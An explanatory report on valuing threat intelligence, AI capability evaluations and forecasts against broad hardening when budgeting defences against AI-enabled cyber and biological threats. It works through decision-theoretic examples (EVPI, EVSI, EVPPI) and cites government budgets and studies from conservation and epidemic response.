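# The value of threat intelligence and capability forecasting in planning defences against AI-enabled threats

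## What is the choice between better information and broad hardening?

An AI-enabled threat is a harm that people could cause more easily, or on a larger scale, with the help of an artificial intelligence system. Much of the policy debate concerns attacks on computer systems and the deliberate spread of disease. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real cyberattacks. They have much less evidence on biological threats. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon, although the tests did not show that they would.

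Anyone who pays for protection, whether a ministry, the board of a hospital group or a charitable foundation, has to plan on evidence of this quality and without enough money to address every threat. Some threats are already here, some may come in two years, and some may never come. The planner can spend money on learning which is which or on measures that will help in any case, but money spent on one is not available for the other.

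### What the money can buy

Information here means anything a planner learns before committing the rest of the budget. In cyber security, it might be a report that a criminal group has begun using an AI model to write fraudulent emails to hospital staff. In biology, it might be an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Information protects people only if someone acts differently because of it.

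Broad hardening is protection that reduces harm from many threats at once. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, makes a stolen password much less useful, whether the thief got it with an AI-written email or bought it from another thief. Filters and ventilation remove airborne particles from indoor air regardless of which virus the particles carry. Other examples are fast patching (the prompt repair of known software flaws) and offline backups. Each measure still has limits, so cleaning the air does not protect people from contaminated food.

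Tailored defence is protection against one particular threat, such as a program that recognises a single family of malicious software or a vaccine against a single virus. A good vaccine can protect people far better than an air filter if the expected threat arrives, but it goes unused if a different one does. It must still be kept in usable condition, so tailored defence is expensive to maintain as well as to develop. In its budget plan for medical countermeasures up to 2029, the US health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR, 2026) expects to move up to thirteen newly developed products into the national stockpile, and acknowledges that the stockpile's budget has not kept pace with the cost of what it should hold.

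The line between broad and tailored measures is blurry in practice. In the same plan, pandemic influenza gets the largest investment of any single threat, followed by drugs that work against a wide range of microbes. Part of the influenza money pays for manufacturing capacity, which a government might be able to switch to another vaccine in an emergency, so this tailored spending may also help against other threats. Wide-range drugs still have limits, since an antibiotic that works on dozens of bacteria is useless against a flu virus. Asking how many of the plausible threats a measure covers is more accurate than classifying it as broad or tailored.

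Tailored defence needs information far more than broad hardening does. A planner who stockpiles a vaccine is betting on a particular virus and will want to know how likely that threat is. Air filters work against many airborne pathogens, so the decision to fit them depends much less on predicting which one will appear. Investment in information therefore tends to go with tailored defence, and broad hardening is the alternative for a planner who doubts that good enough information will come in time.

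### Attackers, models and the future

Planners can buy information about three quite different things.

Threat intelligence describes who is attacking or preparing to attack, with what tools and against which targets. It comes from government security agencies, private security firms, and AI companies, which can see some of the misuse of their own models. Its main users are network operators deciding what to patch this week, police, and the biosecurity officials who watch for groups seeking dangerous materials.

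In a capability evaluation, testers give an existing AI model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol, and treat the results as evidence of what people could do with its help. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, as do state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and governments use them to judge how worried to be.

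A capability forecast is a prediction about future models and the harm that may follow from them, with a date and a probability attached. Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records. The natural users are funders and anyone whose defences take years to build.

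One worry is that AI could help a beginner work with a dangerous virus. An intelligence officer would look for a group that is trying to obtain the virus. An evaluator would test whether a given model offers a beginner any real help with laboratory work. A forecaster would estimate the probability that an open-weight model will offer that help by the end of 2028. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, so nobody can later withdraw access to it. The three findings can easily suggest different levels of threat. For example, a model may be able to help when no group is looking for help, or there may be a determined group that no current model could help much.

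Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, argue that tests of a model's capabilities have limited power to predict risk, because the harm also depends on how people deploy the model and how well prepared society is. They propose measuring preparedness directly, with indicators such as how quickly organisations install patches or how large the stocks of medical countermeasures are. When they tried the method on Australia, they found plausible gaps, for instance in health stockpiles, but had no agreed standard for how much resilience is enough. Still, unlike a forecast, such measurements can show planners where more hardening would do the most good, even when they don't know which threat is coming.

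### Adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for spending on society's defences, as distinct from controls on AI itself. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they spread. It contrasts this with "capability-modifying interventions", such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who may use it.

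They argue that controls on models will weaken with time. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another firm offered the same performance for about a tenth of the price. As costs fall, more developers can build a given capability, and some will release it without safeguards. Small teams can also cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Controls block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model without knowledge of virology can't help a medical student with that subject.

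Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a sequence of five steps in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation works on the last three. Their running example is spear phishing, a fraudulent email written for one particular recipient. A company can make its employees' contact details hard to find, so that fewer such emails get written. It can restrict access to sensitive files, so that a successful email yields less. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, which makes the stolen files less valuable. For an attack on the power grid, they suggest backup power for hospitals and rehearsals for restarting the system. Most of these measures are broad hardening. Backup power, for example, also helps a hospital when a storm causes the outage.

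The paper, however, recommends funding both risk measurement and adaptation, and does not favour hardening over information. It describes adaptation as a repeating cycle that begins with identifying, forecasting and assessing risks. Society chooses its responses only after this step, then puts them in place and measures whether they work. Early information gives society more time to respond. For example, the paper cites two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which paid to harden infrastructure because they expected AI systems that find software flaws to become widespread. The paper leaves open how to divide a budget between measuring risk and adapting to it.

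Forecasting may not always have to come first. Backups, for example, are useful even when defenders know little about who will attack. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) treats resilience as a hedge for a country that does not know which AI harms it will face. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents in complex, tightly connected systems are inevitable because nobody can foresee how the parts will fail together. If Perrow is right, predicting individual failures is of limited use, and it is much more useful to be able to recover from them. But Jackson is mainly concerned with AI systems that fail by accident. His argument applies only partly to deliberate attacks, because an attacker has to pick a target and prepare, which leaves traces that intelligence officers can sometimes find.

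Bengio and colleagues define resilience as a society's ability to withstand a shock, keep working during it, repair the damage and adapt to reduce the harm from the next one. Their examples of defences against biological attack include screening orders for synthetic DNA, early-detection networks, quarantine, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. Against cyberattack, they list multi-factor authentication, splitting networks into segments, and restoring systems from offline backups. They find current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI-enabled harm, and the examples come from experience with threats that did not involve AI.

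Planners are unsure about both the threat and the remedy, so hardening is not necessarily a safer choice than gathering information. Bengio and colleagues note that it is hard to design targeted measures without knowing which risks are likely or serious, and that evidence on effectiveness is thin even for better-understood risks. Testing whether a defence works therefore also provides information, which may be more useful than another estimate of the threat. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm data can leave people exposed.

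Organisations are also likely to invest too little in hardening because others share the benefits. For example, a supplier that secures its network also protects its customers, who do not pay it for doing so.

### What governments spend

Government budgets give a rough sense of scale. The UK government plans to give the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). Its American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million, with $28 million requested for fiscal 2027, part of which would go to promoting American AI rather than studying threats. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the current budget at $15 million and estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it in preparing for AI.

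US civilian agencies will spend about $12.5 billion on cyber security in fiscal 2026, according to the White House figures in GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026), and the request for 2027 is $12.2 billion. This protective spending is more than a thousand times CAISI's budget.

In biology, American defences are largely tailored to particular threats. The fiscal 2026 operating plan from ASPR (2026) comes to about $3.7 billion, including $1.05 billion for BARDA, which develops new drugs and vaccines, $1 billion for the national stockpile, and $850 million for Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures against particular threats. Hospital preparedness, which helps in almost any emergency, gets $240 million. The programme for "Disease X", a placeholder name for a pathogen not yet identified, gets $10 million. The balance may shift, as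 ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would cut BARDA to $654 million and BioShield to $725 million, and raise a line for pandemic preparedness and biodefence from $10 million to $327 million.

The thousand-to-one ratio is imperfect because nearly all of the cyber money would be necessary without AI, and some of it buys information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, helps others secure their networks and passes them threat intelligence. Its budget was about $3 billion before the recent rounds of cuts, and Government Executive (2026) reports that the 2027 request would cut around $707 million. The civilian total also leaves out spending on the intelligence services and what laboratories spend on testing their own models.

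If one counts only public money labelled as AI spending, information can receive more than hardening. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects to safeguard societal systems, which is small compared with the institute's annual budget. Private money is harder to classify. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on AI resilience, but it is unclear from the pledge how much will go to that work.

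### When information is worth paying for

Information is worth money only if it could change what somebody does, so none of these ratios shows whether it gets too little money or too much.

Suppose a health ministry can afford either cleaner air in its hospitals or a stockpile of vaccine against one virus. Researchers offer to test whether current AI models give beginners real help in working with that virus. If the ministry would choose cleaner air whatever the result, perhaps because the filters also reduce ordinary winter infections, the study has no value for this decision. If a clear finding of help would lead the ministry to buy the vaccine instead, the study is useful, and its value rises with the harm that buying the wrong protection would do.

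The same study may be worth a great deal to someone else. A laboratory that is about to publish its model's parameters cannot take them back afterwards, and a bad result could stop the release. The value of information therefore depends on who is deciding and what options they have, so it can only be worked out for a particular decision.

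## How is the value of a forecast calculated?

The usual method comes from business statistics. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, new edition 2000) to make the theory of probability and preference usable for practical sampling problems, such as how many items from a batch a manufacturer should test before shipping it. The value of the tests is how much they improve the final decision, on average.

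Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) argued that this calculation must include consequences as well as probabilities. Claude Shannon's measure of information depends only on how likely a message was, so two equally unlikely messages contain the same amount of information, even if one is about a bankruptcy and the other is about dinner. Intelligence agencies had a similar problem. In *A Value for Information*, which the CIA released in 1996, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet missiles or the exact number of Soviet interceptors, since the answer should guide which collection systems to buy.

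### Two threats and three defences

Suppose a health ministry expects exactly one of two attacks but does not know which. Threat C is a cyberattack that shuts down hospital computers, and threat B is the deliberate release of a virus. The ministry gives C a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, based on present evidence. Statisticians call these prior probabilities, or priors, because they come before any new evidence.

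The ministry can afford one of three defences. Broad hardening, in this case spare hospital capacity and well-rehearsed emergency procedures, averts 550 units of loss whichever attack comes. Each of the two tailored defences averts 800 units if the attack it is designed for comes and 100 if the other one does.

| Defence | Loss averted if C comes | Loss averted if B comes | Average, weighted by the priors |
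|---|---|---|---|
| Broad hardening | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| Tailored to C | 800 | 100 | 520 |
| Tailored to B | 100 | 800 | 380 |

The last column gives each defence's average outcome, weighted by probability. For the defence tailored to C, this is 0.6 × 800 + 0.4 × 100 = 520. Broad hardening has the highest average, so the ministry should choose it if it learns nothing more.

The ministry can measure outcomes in lives, pounds or any other unit, as long as it uses the same unit for all of them. Health economists often convert health into money. In Britain, for example, NICE, which advises on what the health service should pay for, values a year of healthy life at about £20,000 to £30,000 (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021, *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health*). Putting a money value on the largest disasters is harder. Barrett (2017), in *Value of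 GCR Information*, notes that published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, and so compares options by how much risk they remove for their cost.

The ministry's choice would change if C became likely enough. If p is the probability of C, the defence tailored to C averts 800p + 100(1 − p) units on average, which is more than 550 once p is above 450/700, or about 0.643. This probability, at which the planner's best choice changes from one defence to another, is the decision threshold. (The cost-loss model that weather forecasters use is a simpler version of this calculation, with two options.) By the same arithmetic, the defence tailored to B is best once the probability of B is above 0.643, which means that the probability of C is below about 0.357. Between 0.357 and 0.643, broad hardening is best, so two officials who put the probability of C at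 0.4 and 0.6 would still choose the same defence.

If somebody could tell the ministry for certain which attack was coming, it would always build the right tailored defence and avert 800 units. Without that knowledge it averts 550. The difference of 250 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The general formula is:

EVPI = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ v(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · v(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world (C or B), p(s) is its prior probability, a is one of the defences, and v(a, s) is the loss that defence a averts in state s. Σₛ means summing over the states, and maxₐ means taking the best defence. The first term applies when the ministry learns the state before picking a defence, and the subtracted term applies when it has to pick without knowing the state.

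Barrett, who applied the method to asteroid impacts and nuclear war, treats the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as an upper limit on what anyone should spend to reduce uncertainty. The ministry can therefore turn down any study that costs more than 250 units without assessing its quality.

EVPI can be low even when uncertainty is wide. Jackson and colleagues work through a model in which halving pollution from traffic would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year (95% interval). If a city would halve the pollution to prevent even 100 strokes a year, hardly any study could change its decision. The same methods can also estimate the value of resolving just one of a model's unknowns.

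### What an imperfect report is worth

Real forecasts and evaluations are sometimes wrong. Suppose a team of analysts offers to study the evidence and report either C or B, and suppose they are right 70% of the time whichever attack is coming. The ministry can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to trust them:

p(s | x) = p(x | s) · p(s) / p(x)

Here x is the report, p(x | s) is the probability of that report if the state is s, and p(x) is the overall probability of receiving it. The result, p(s | x), is the posterior, the probability of state s given the report.

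The analysts report C correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and wrongly with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the ministry receives a report of C with probability 0.54. Given that report, the probability of C is 0.42/0.54, or about 0.778. This is above the threshold of 0.643, so the ministry builds the defence tailored to C, which averts about 0.778 × 800 + 0.222 × 100 = 644 units on average.

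The analysts report B correctly with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and wrongly with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so they report B with probability 0.46. The posterior probability of B is 0.28/0.46, or about 0.609. B is now the more likely threat, but its probability is still below the threshold. The defence tailored to B would avert about 526 units on average, so the ministry stays with broad hardening, which would avert 550.

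Averaging over the two possible reports gives 0.54 × 644.4 + 0.46 × 550 = 601. Without the analysts the figure was 550, so their report is worth 51 units. This is the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

EVSI = Σₓ p(x) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | x) · v(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · v(a, s)

The part after the minus sign is the same as in the EVPI formula. In the part before it, the ministry now chooses the best defence for each possible report x, using the posterior probabilities, and weights the result by the chance of receiving that report.

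If the analysts are right only 60% of the time, they report C with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the posterior probability of C is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.692. The ministry still builds the defence tailored to C, which averts about 585 units on average. The analysts report B with probability 0.48, which leaves the two threats equally likely, so the ministry stays with hardening. The overall average is 0.52 × 584.6 + 0.48 × 550 = 568 units, so EVSI is 18, almost two thirds lower than at 70% accuracy.

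EVSI cannot be negative for a planner who uses the information well, because the planner can always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats EVSI as an upper limit on the gain in practice for people, who may misread a signal or trust it too much. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, gives a related theorem, which says it is better to wait for the result of a free experiment if the result might change a decision and waiting does no harm. Planners who face an attacker can seldom meet that last condition, because delay usually does some harm.

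The method also assumes that the ministry cares only about averages. With the 70% analysts, there is a 12% chance that they report C, the ministry builds the defence tailored to C, and B arrives, in which case the ministry averts only 100 units. Broad hardening always averts more than that, so the report would be worth less than 51 to a ministry that particularly fears the worst case.

### Spending the same money on hardening

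Jackson and colleagues call a study cost-effective if its EVSI is greater than its cost. A ministry with a fixed budget also has to consider what else the money could buy. Suppose the analysts' fee could instead pay for extra hardening that raises the loss averted from 550 to 580. The 70% analysts would be a better purchase than the hardening because they raise the loss averted to 601, but the 60% analysts would be a worse one because they raise it only to 568.

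The existing level of hardening has an even larger effect. If broad hardening already averted 750 units, perfect information would raise the result from 750 to 800, so EVPI would be 50. The decision threshold would rise to about 0.929 because the alternative to the tailored defence would be much better. After a report of C from the 70% analysts, the probability of C would still be 0.778, below the new threshold. The ministry would therefore stay with hardening whatever they reported, and their reports would have no value. Only analysts who were right at least about 90% of the time could change the decision.

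The 70% report reduces the ministry's uncertainty by the same amount in both cases, but it is worth 51 in one and zero in the other. Measures based only on beliefs do not capture this difference. For example, *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models find informative questions, and a question scores highly if its answer moves the price on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The best models scored only slightly above a baseline that picked moments at random.

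### Why a weak signal can be worth exactly nothing

The C and B example has the same structure as one in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* by De Lara and Gossner (2019), where a steady option is best over a middle range of probabilities and a specialised option is best at each end. They prove that if every possible result leaves the planner inside the middle range, the information has exactly zero value.

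A report of C has value to the ministry only if it raises the probability of C from 0.6 to above 0.643. To do this, analysts have to be right more than about 54.5% of the time. The work of analysts who are right 54% of the time therefore has no value to the ministry, even though they do slightly better than a coin toss.

| How often the analysts are right | EVSI with hardening at 550 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
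| 54% | 0 |
| 60% | 18 |
| 70% | 51 |
| 80% | 110 |
| 90% | 180 |
| 100% | 250 |

The forecast's value rises faster at higher levels of accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% adds 33 units, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 70. Above about 73%, a report of B also becomes strong enough to act on, so the ministry has two ways to benefit.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information adds nothing to the value of a decision, so useful information must bring increasing returns over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, infer from this that buyers will not purchase small quantities of information, that a small change in its price can move them from buying none to buying a lot, and that people will tend to specialise in producing it.

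A ministry that commissions one cheap, vague forecast may therefore get nothing for its money. Several weak forecasts can still be useful when combined. Suppose five teams work independently and each is right 54% of the time. One team's report is worthless alone, but if the ministry builds the defence tailored to C only when at least four teams report C, the five reports together are worth about 11 units. Combining the reports would not add value in this way if the teams all relied on the same evidence.

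The result has exceptions. A planner at the threshold can benefit from very slight evidence. If the prior probability of C were 0.643, analysts with 55% accuracy would be worth about 16 units, whereas at a prior of 0.6 they are worth only 1.5. Slight evidence also has a small value when the choice is one of degree, such as how many doses to stockpile, because a small change in belief then leads to a small change in the order. De Lara and Gossner show that this value is roughly proportional to the square of the change in belief.

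Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. If the planner can choose the most useful form for a given amount, even a small amount has some value. For the ministry, a source that reveals the truth one time in 100 and otherwise reports nothing is worth 2.5 units, a one in a hundred chance of gaining the full 250, while a team that always reports and is right 54% of the time is worth zero. This favours sources that occasionally find something conclusive, such as an intercepted plan, over sources that regularly supply weak evidence.

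### When one source is better for everyone

A government may want to buy information once and share it among many users, such as hospitals, network operators and vaccine agencies. These users have different defences and prior beliefs, so it would be useful to know whether one source is better for all of them. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) shows that one source is at least as good as another for every decision if adding random errors to its results could reproduce the results of the other.

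The 70% analysts pass this test against the 60% analysts. Someone who receives the 70% report can reverse it at random with probability 0.25. The altered report is right with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, so it's as good as the 60% report. A planner with the 70% analysts could therefore do anything that the 60% analysts would make possible. The lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* (QuantEcon) calls the altered version a garbling, and shows that no further processing can restore the information that the random errors removed.

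In many pairs of sources, neither passes the test against the other. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are only two states, the comparison depends only on two kinds of error, which here are missing C when it is coming and reporting C when it is not. Suppose a cautious team never misses C but also reports it half the time when B is coming, while a sceptical team never reports C wrongly but misses it half the time. For a ministry that gives C a probability of 0.6, the cautious team is worth 110 units and the sceptical team 75. For a ministry that gives C a probability of 0.4, the values are reversed. Neither team is better for every ministry, and a single accuracy score would hide the difference between them.

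A planner who already has one source also needs to know what another would add. Amin and colleagues call this the marginal value of a signal. It is the value of both signals together minus the value of the one the planner already has. If a second team of 70% analysts works independently of the first, the two reports together are worth 82 units, so the second adds 31. If the second team merely repeats the first team's conclusion, its report adds nothing.

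A second report that repeats the first can even do harm if the ministry does not notice the repetition. When both reports name B, a ministry that thinks they are independent will raise the probability of B to about 0.78, although the correct figure is still 0.609. It will then build the defence tailored to B, which averts 526 units on average, instead of staying with hardening, which averts 550. Over all the possible reports, this mistake reduces the value of the information from 51 to 40. Amin and colleagues studied the same error in people who receive advice from an AI system and found conditions in which an informative signal makes decisions worse. Threat reports often share sources, so planners should check where each report's evidence came from before counting it as confirmation.

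### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these numbers are calculated from the 0.6 the ministry assigned to C. Critics can fairly object that nobody knows such a figure for an attack that has never happened, and that multiplying a guess by other guesses does not make it more reliable.

Break-even analysis simplifies the problem by working backwards from the price of a signal to the accuracy that would justify it. In the example, EVSI is 330q − 180 for analysts who are right with probability q, where q is between about 0.545 and 0.73. Spending the money on more hardening instead was worth 30 units, so the analysts break even when 330q − 180 = 30, which gives a q of about 0.636. The ministry therefore doesn't need an exact estimate of their accuracy and only has to judge whether they would be right more than about 64% of the time.

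The ministry can test the prior in the same way. If the analysts are right 70% of the time, paying them gives a better result than the extra hardening for any prior probability of C between about 0.19 and 0.81. Outside that range, the ministry would build a tailored defence regardless, and neither the report nor the extra hardening would help. So officials who disagree widely about the probability of C could still agree to hire the analysts.

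Some planners may not want to state a prior. Whitmeyer also considers a decision-maker who has a set of priors and judges each plan by its worst expected result within that set. Such a ministry could build whichever tailored defence the 70% analysts recommend. This would avert 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 100 = 590 units on average whether C or B was coming, compared with 580 from extra hardening. With a prior of 0.6, the ministry could have averted 601 units, 11 more than without one.

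The calculation assumes that the analysts are right 70% of the time. To check that, the ministry would need a record of earlier reports and what happened afterwards, which may not exist for rare attacks. The losses averted are also estimates, and raising one of them from 550 to 750 made the same report worthless.

The list of threats may also be incomplete. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a third attack that nobody has thought of, with C and B sharing the other 90% in the same proportions as before. Broad hardening works equally well against all three attacks. Either tailored defence averts only 100 units against the third, and if that attack is coming, the analysts, who aren't looking for it, report C or B at random. The value of their work falls from 51 to about 23. The ministry would then reach about 573 units by paying the analysts and 580 by buying the extra hardening, so the hardening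 becomes the better purchase.

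## Which uncertainties are worth paying to resolve?

So far the ministry has been unsure mainly about which attack is coming. Real planners are also unsure how many attackers there are, how much damage they would do and how well each defence works, and they can seldom afford to study everything. They need a separate value for each unknown. Statisticians call this the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), which is the average gain from learning one quantity exactly while everything else stays as uncertain as before:

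EVPPI(φ) = E_φ[ maxₐ E_ψ|φ v(a, φ, ψ) ] − maxₐ E v(a, φ, ψ)

Here φ is the quantity the planner learns, ψ is everything still unknown, and E is the average over the quantities it refers to. The formula works like the one for EVPI, except that the ministry learns only φ before it picks a defence.

Suppose the ministry is also unsure how severe the attack will be and how well hardening will work. The attack is equally likely to be mild or severe, which multiplies every figure for loss averted by 0.2 or 1.8. Hardening is equally likely to avert 500 or 600 units at average severity. Severity accounts for about 98% of the variance in what hardening will achieve, but learning it is worth nothing, because it scales all three defences equally and hardening has the highest average either way. Learning how well hardening works is worth 10 units, because half the time the answer will be 500, and the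 ministry will then gain 20 units by switching to the defence tailored to C, which averts 520.

Severity would matter if the ministry could spend the whole budget on something other than defence. Suppose it could fund cancer screening, which averts 300 units of loss whatever the attackers do. If the ministry learned that the attack would be mild, it would choose screening, because hardening would avert only 110 units. Learning the severity is now worth 95 units. Research on how bad an attack could be may therefore help a treasury decide how much to spend on defence, even if it doesn't help the ministry decide how to divide that money.

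### Uncertainty that changes the choice

*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* (Glynn, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) explains why the most uncertain quantity is often not the best one to study. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) tends to be high when a quantity is very uncertain, when it strongly affects the outcome, and when the options have similar expected values. A quantity's share of the variance in the outcome reflects only the first two of these factors.

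In *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns*, for example, Bradbury, Probert and colleagues (2017) simulated a foot-and-mouth epidemic like Britain's in 2001. In the simulation, officials vaccinate cattle within a ring around each infected farm and have to choose the ring's radius. They don't know whether the vaccine will protect 50%, 70% or 90% of animals, whether immunity will take two, four or six days to develop, or whether vets can give 20,000, 35,000 or 50,000 doses a day.

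With equal weight on all 27 combinations, the best single choice was a 7 km ring, with an expected cost of £891 million. Learning all three unknowns beforehand would save £55 million on average. Learning the daily capacity alone would achieve 96.6% of that saving, because small rings are best when capacity is low and large ones when it is high. Learning the delay before immunity would save nothing, although the longest delay was three times the shortest.

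The uncertainty worth resolving was therefore about the defenders, and officials could settle it by contingency planning. Better figures for the vaccine would have required expensive tests on livestock. Officials didn't need any of this research to decide whether to vaccinate, since every ring in every combination did better than culling alone, which cost about £2 billion. However, the model leaves out export losses, which vaccination can increase. A hospital group preparing for AI-assisted ransomware may be in a similar position. Timing how fast its staff can restore systems from backups could be more useful than a better estimate of the attackers' skill.

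The value of resolving several uncertainties together can differ from the sum of their separate values, which complicates any ranking. Glynn and colleagues give an illustrative comparison of two breast cancer treatments with 21 uncertain parameters. Only two parameters were worth learning on their own, with values equivalent to 0.36 and 0.19 years of healthy life per year across all British patients. Learning both was worth 2.41, more than four times the sum. The preferred treatment was already 99.5% likely to be the better one, so a surprising finding about one parameter would seldom have reversed the choice, but surprises about both might have. A third parameter, worth nothing alone, added almost all the remaining value.

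They therefore recommend ranking the unknowns one at a time, starting with the most valuable and then choosing whichever adds most once the planner knows the earlier ones. A funder who judges proposals one at a time could reject both a study of what AI models can do and a study of what attackers want, although the two together would have changed the funder's plans.

### How much of the budget to spend on research

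Conservationists face the same choice between studying a problem and acting on it. In *How much is new information worth?*, Maxwell, Rhodes and colleagues (2015) studied a declining koala population in Queensland, where cars, dogs and disease were killing the animals. Managers were unsure about survival and birth rates and about how habitat affected the threats. Maxwell and colleagues calculated that resolving these uncertainties was worth at most 1.7% of the management budget, because some actions were so much more cost-efficient than others that better data would rarely change the plan. When they made the actions similar in cost efficiency, the value of information rose up to fortyfold.

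For comparison, monitoring often takes 10% or more of conservation budgets in developed countries, according to The Applied Ecologist's Blog's *Editor's Choice 55:5* (2018). The figures are not strictly comparable, since monitoring has other uses, such as showing donors what their money achieved. In *A dilemma in conservation practice*, du Toit (2014), the journal editor who handled the koala paper, draws on it to advise managers to act at once if one option is clearly more cost-efficient, and to do the research first if the options look about equal.

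Research on preventing respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of serious lung infections in infants, fits this rule. *Health and economic burden of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) disease* covers 72 countries and finds that better data are most valuable where the best policy switches, first from doing nothing to protecting babies through their mothers, and then to giving them antibodies directly.

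Research can also be worth far more than 1.7%. Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, asked experts about 20 threats to 976 species and ecological communities in New South Wales. Managing a threat on present knowledge raised expected persistence, a score from 0 to 100%, by an average of 3.3 percentage points per species. With perfect information, the gain would be 12.6 points. The experts often could not tell whether a species would do better with or without management, so the options were close. But these figures don't subtract the cost of getting the information, and the largest gains came from learning about frequent fires, which are notoriously hard to study.

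In the same study, learning how well each action reduces its target threat had almost no value. Taking action never reduced a threat less than doing nothing, so the exact figure could not change the decision. The same is true of much broad hardening. A company that can easily afford multi-factor authentication, and knows that it helps, does not need to know precisely how much. The figure becomes useful when authentication competes with something else for the same money. Nicol and colleagues similarly note that their result might change if managers had to choose between two threats.

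### Counting more than one threat

An analysis that covers one threat at a time will undervalue broad protection, because it leaves out the benefits against other threats. Barrett shows how much this can matter by comparing two ways to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The first is a tailored defence, a system for tracking and deflecting asteroids that would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years. In his model, it does nothing about nuclear war or dark comets, which are hard to see in time. The second is broad protection, a stockpile of cheap food that would feed seven billion people for a year after any of these disasters, at a cost of $1.8 trillion.

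Barrett compares the two options by how much each reduces the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar, because he doubts that the usual dollar values for saving a life make sense for losses that large. He treats every catastrophe as equally bad, so assigning a dollar value to one would multiply both options' benefits by the same factor and wouldn't change which is better.

This also gives him a way to value research in dollars. He asks how large the research bill could be before the option chosen after the research became no more cost-effective than the option the planner would have chosen anyway. The answer is:

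Value of research = E[ c_b × (Δ_a / Δ_b) − c_a ]

Here c is an option's cost and Δ is how much it reduces the yearly probability of catastrophe. The subscripts b and a mark the best options before and after the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner would have paid $10 billion to remove one unit of risk, then learns from the research how to remove two units for $12 billion. Two units would have cost $20 billion at the old rate, so the research was worth up to $8 billion.

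| Option | Cost | Risk reduction per dollar, with nuclear war | Risk reduction per dollar, without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid tracking | $7.5 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Food stockpile | $1.8 trillion | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The stockpile is two and a half times as cost-effective as asteroid tracking if the analysis includes nuclear war, but tracking is twenty times as cost-effective as the stockpile if it covers only asteroids and comets. The ranking reverses because Barrett's average estimate for nuclear war is more than 40 times his estimate for all impacts together, and only the stockpile is assumed to protect against nuclear war.

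Perfect information is also worth less when nuclear war is out of scope, at $400 million instead of about $2 billion. With nuclear war included, the stockpile looks best, but there is a 20% chance that tracking is actually better, partly because the risk of nuclear war might be close to zero. With it excluded, tracking is best with a probability of 99.9%, so research would hardly ever change the choice. The value of information still falls only to a fifth, probably because in the rare cases where tracking is the wrong choice, the planner should have been buying a $1.8 trillion stockpile, and even a small gain in efficiency on that sum is a lot of money.

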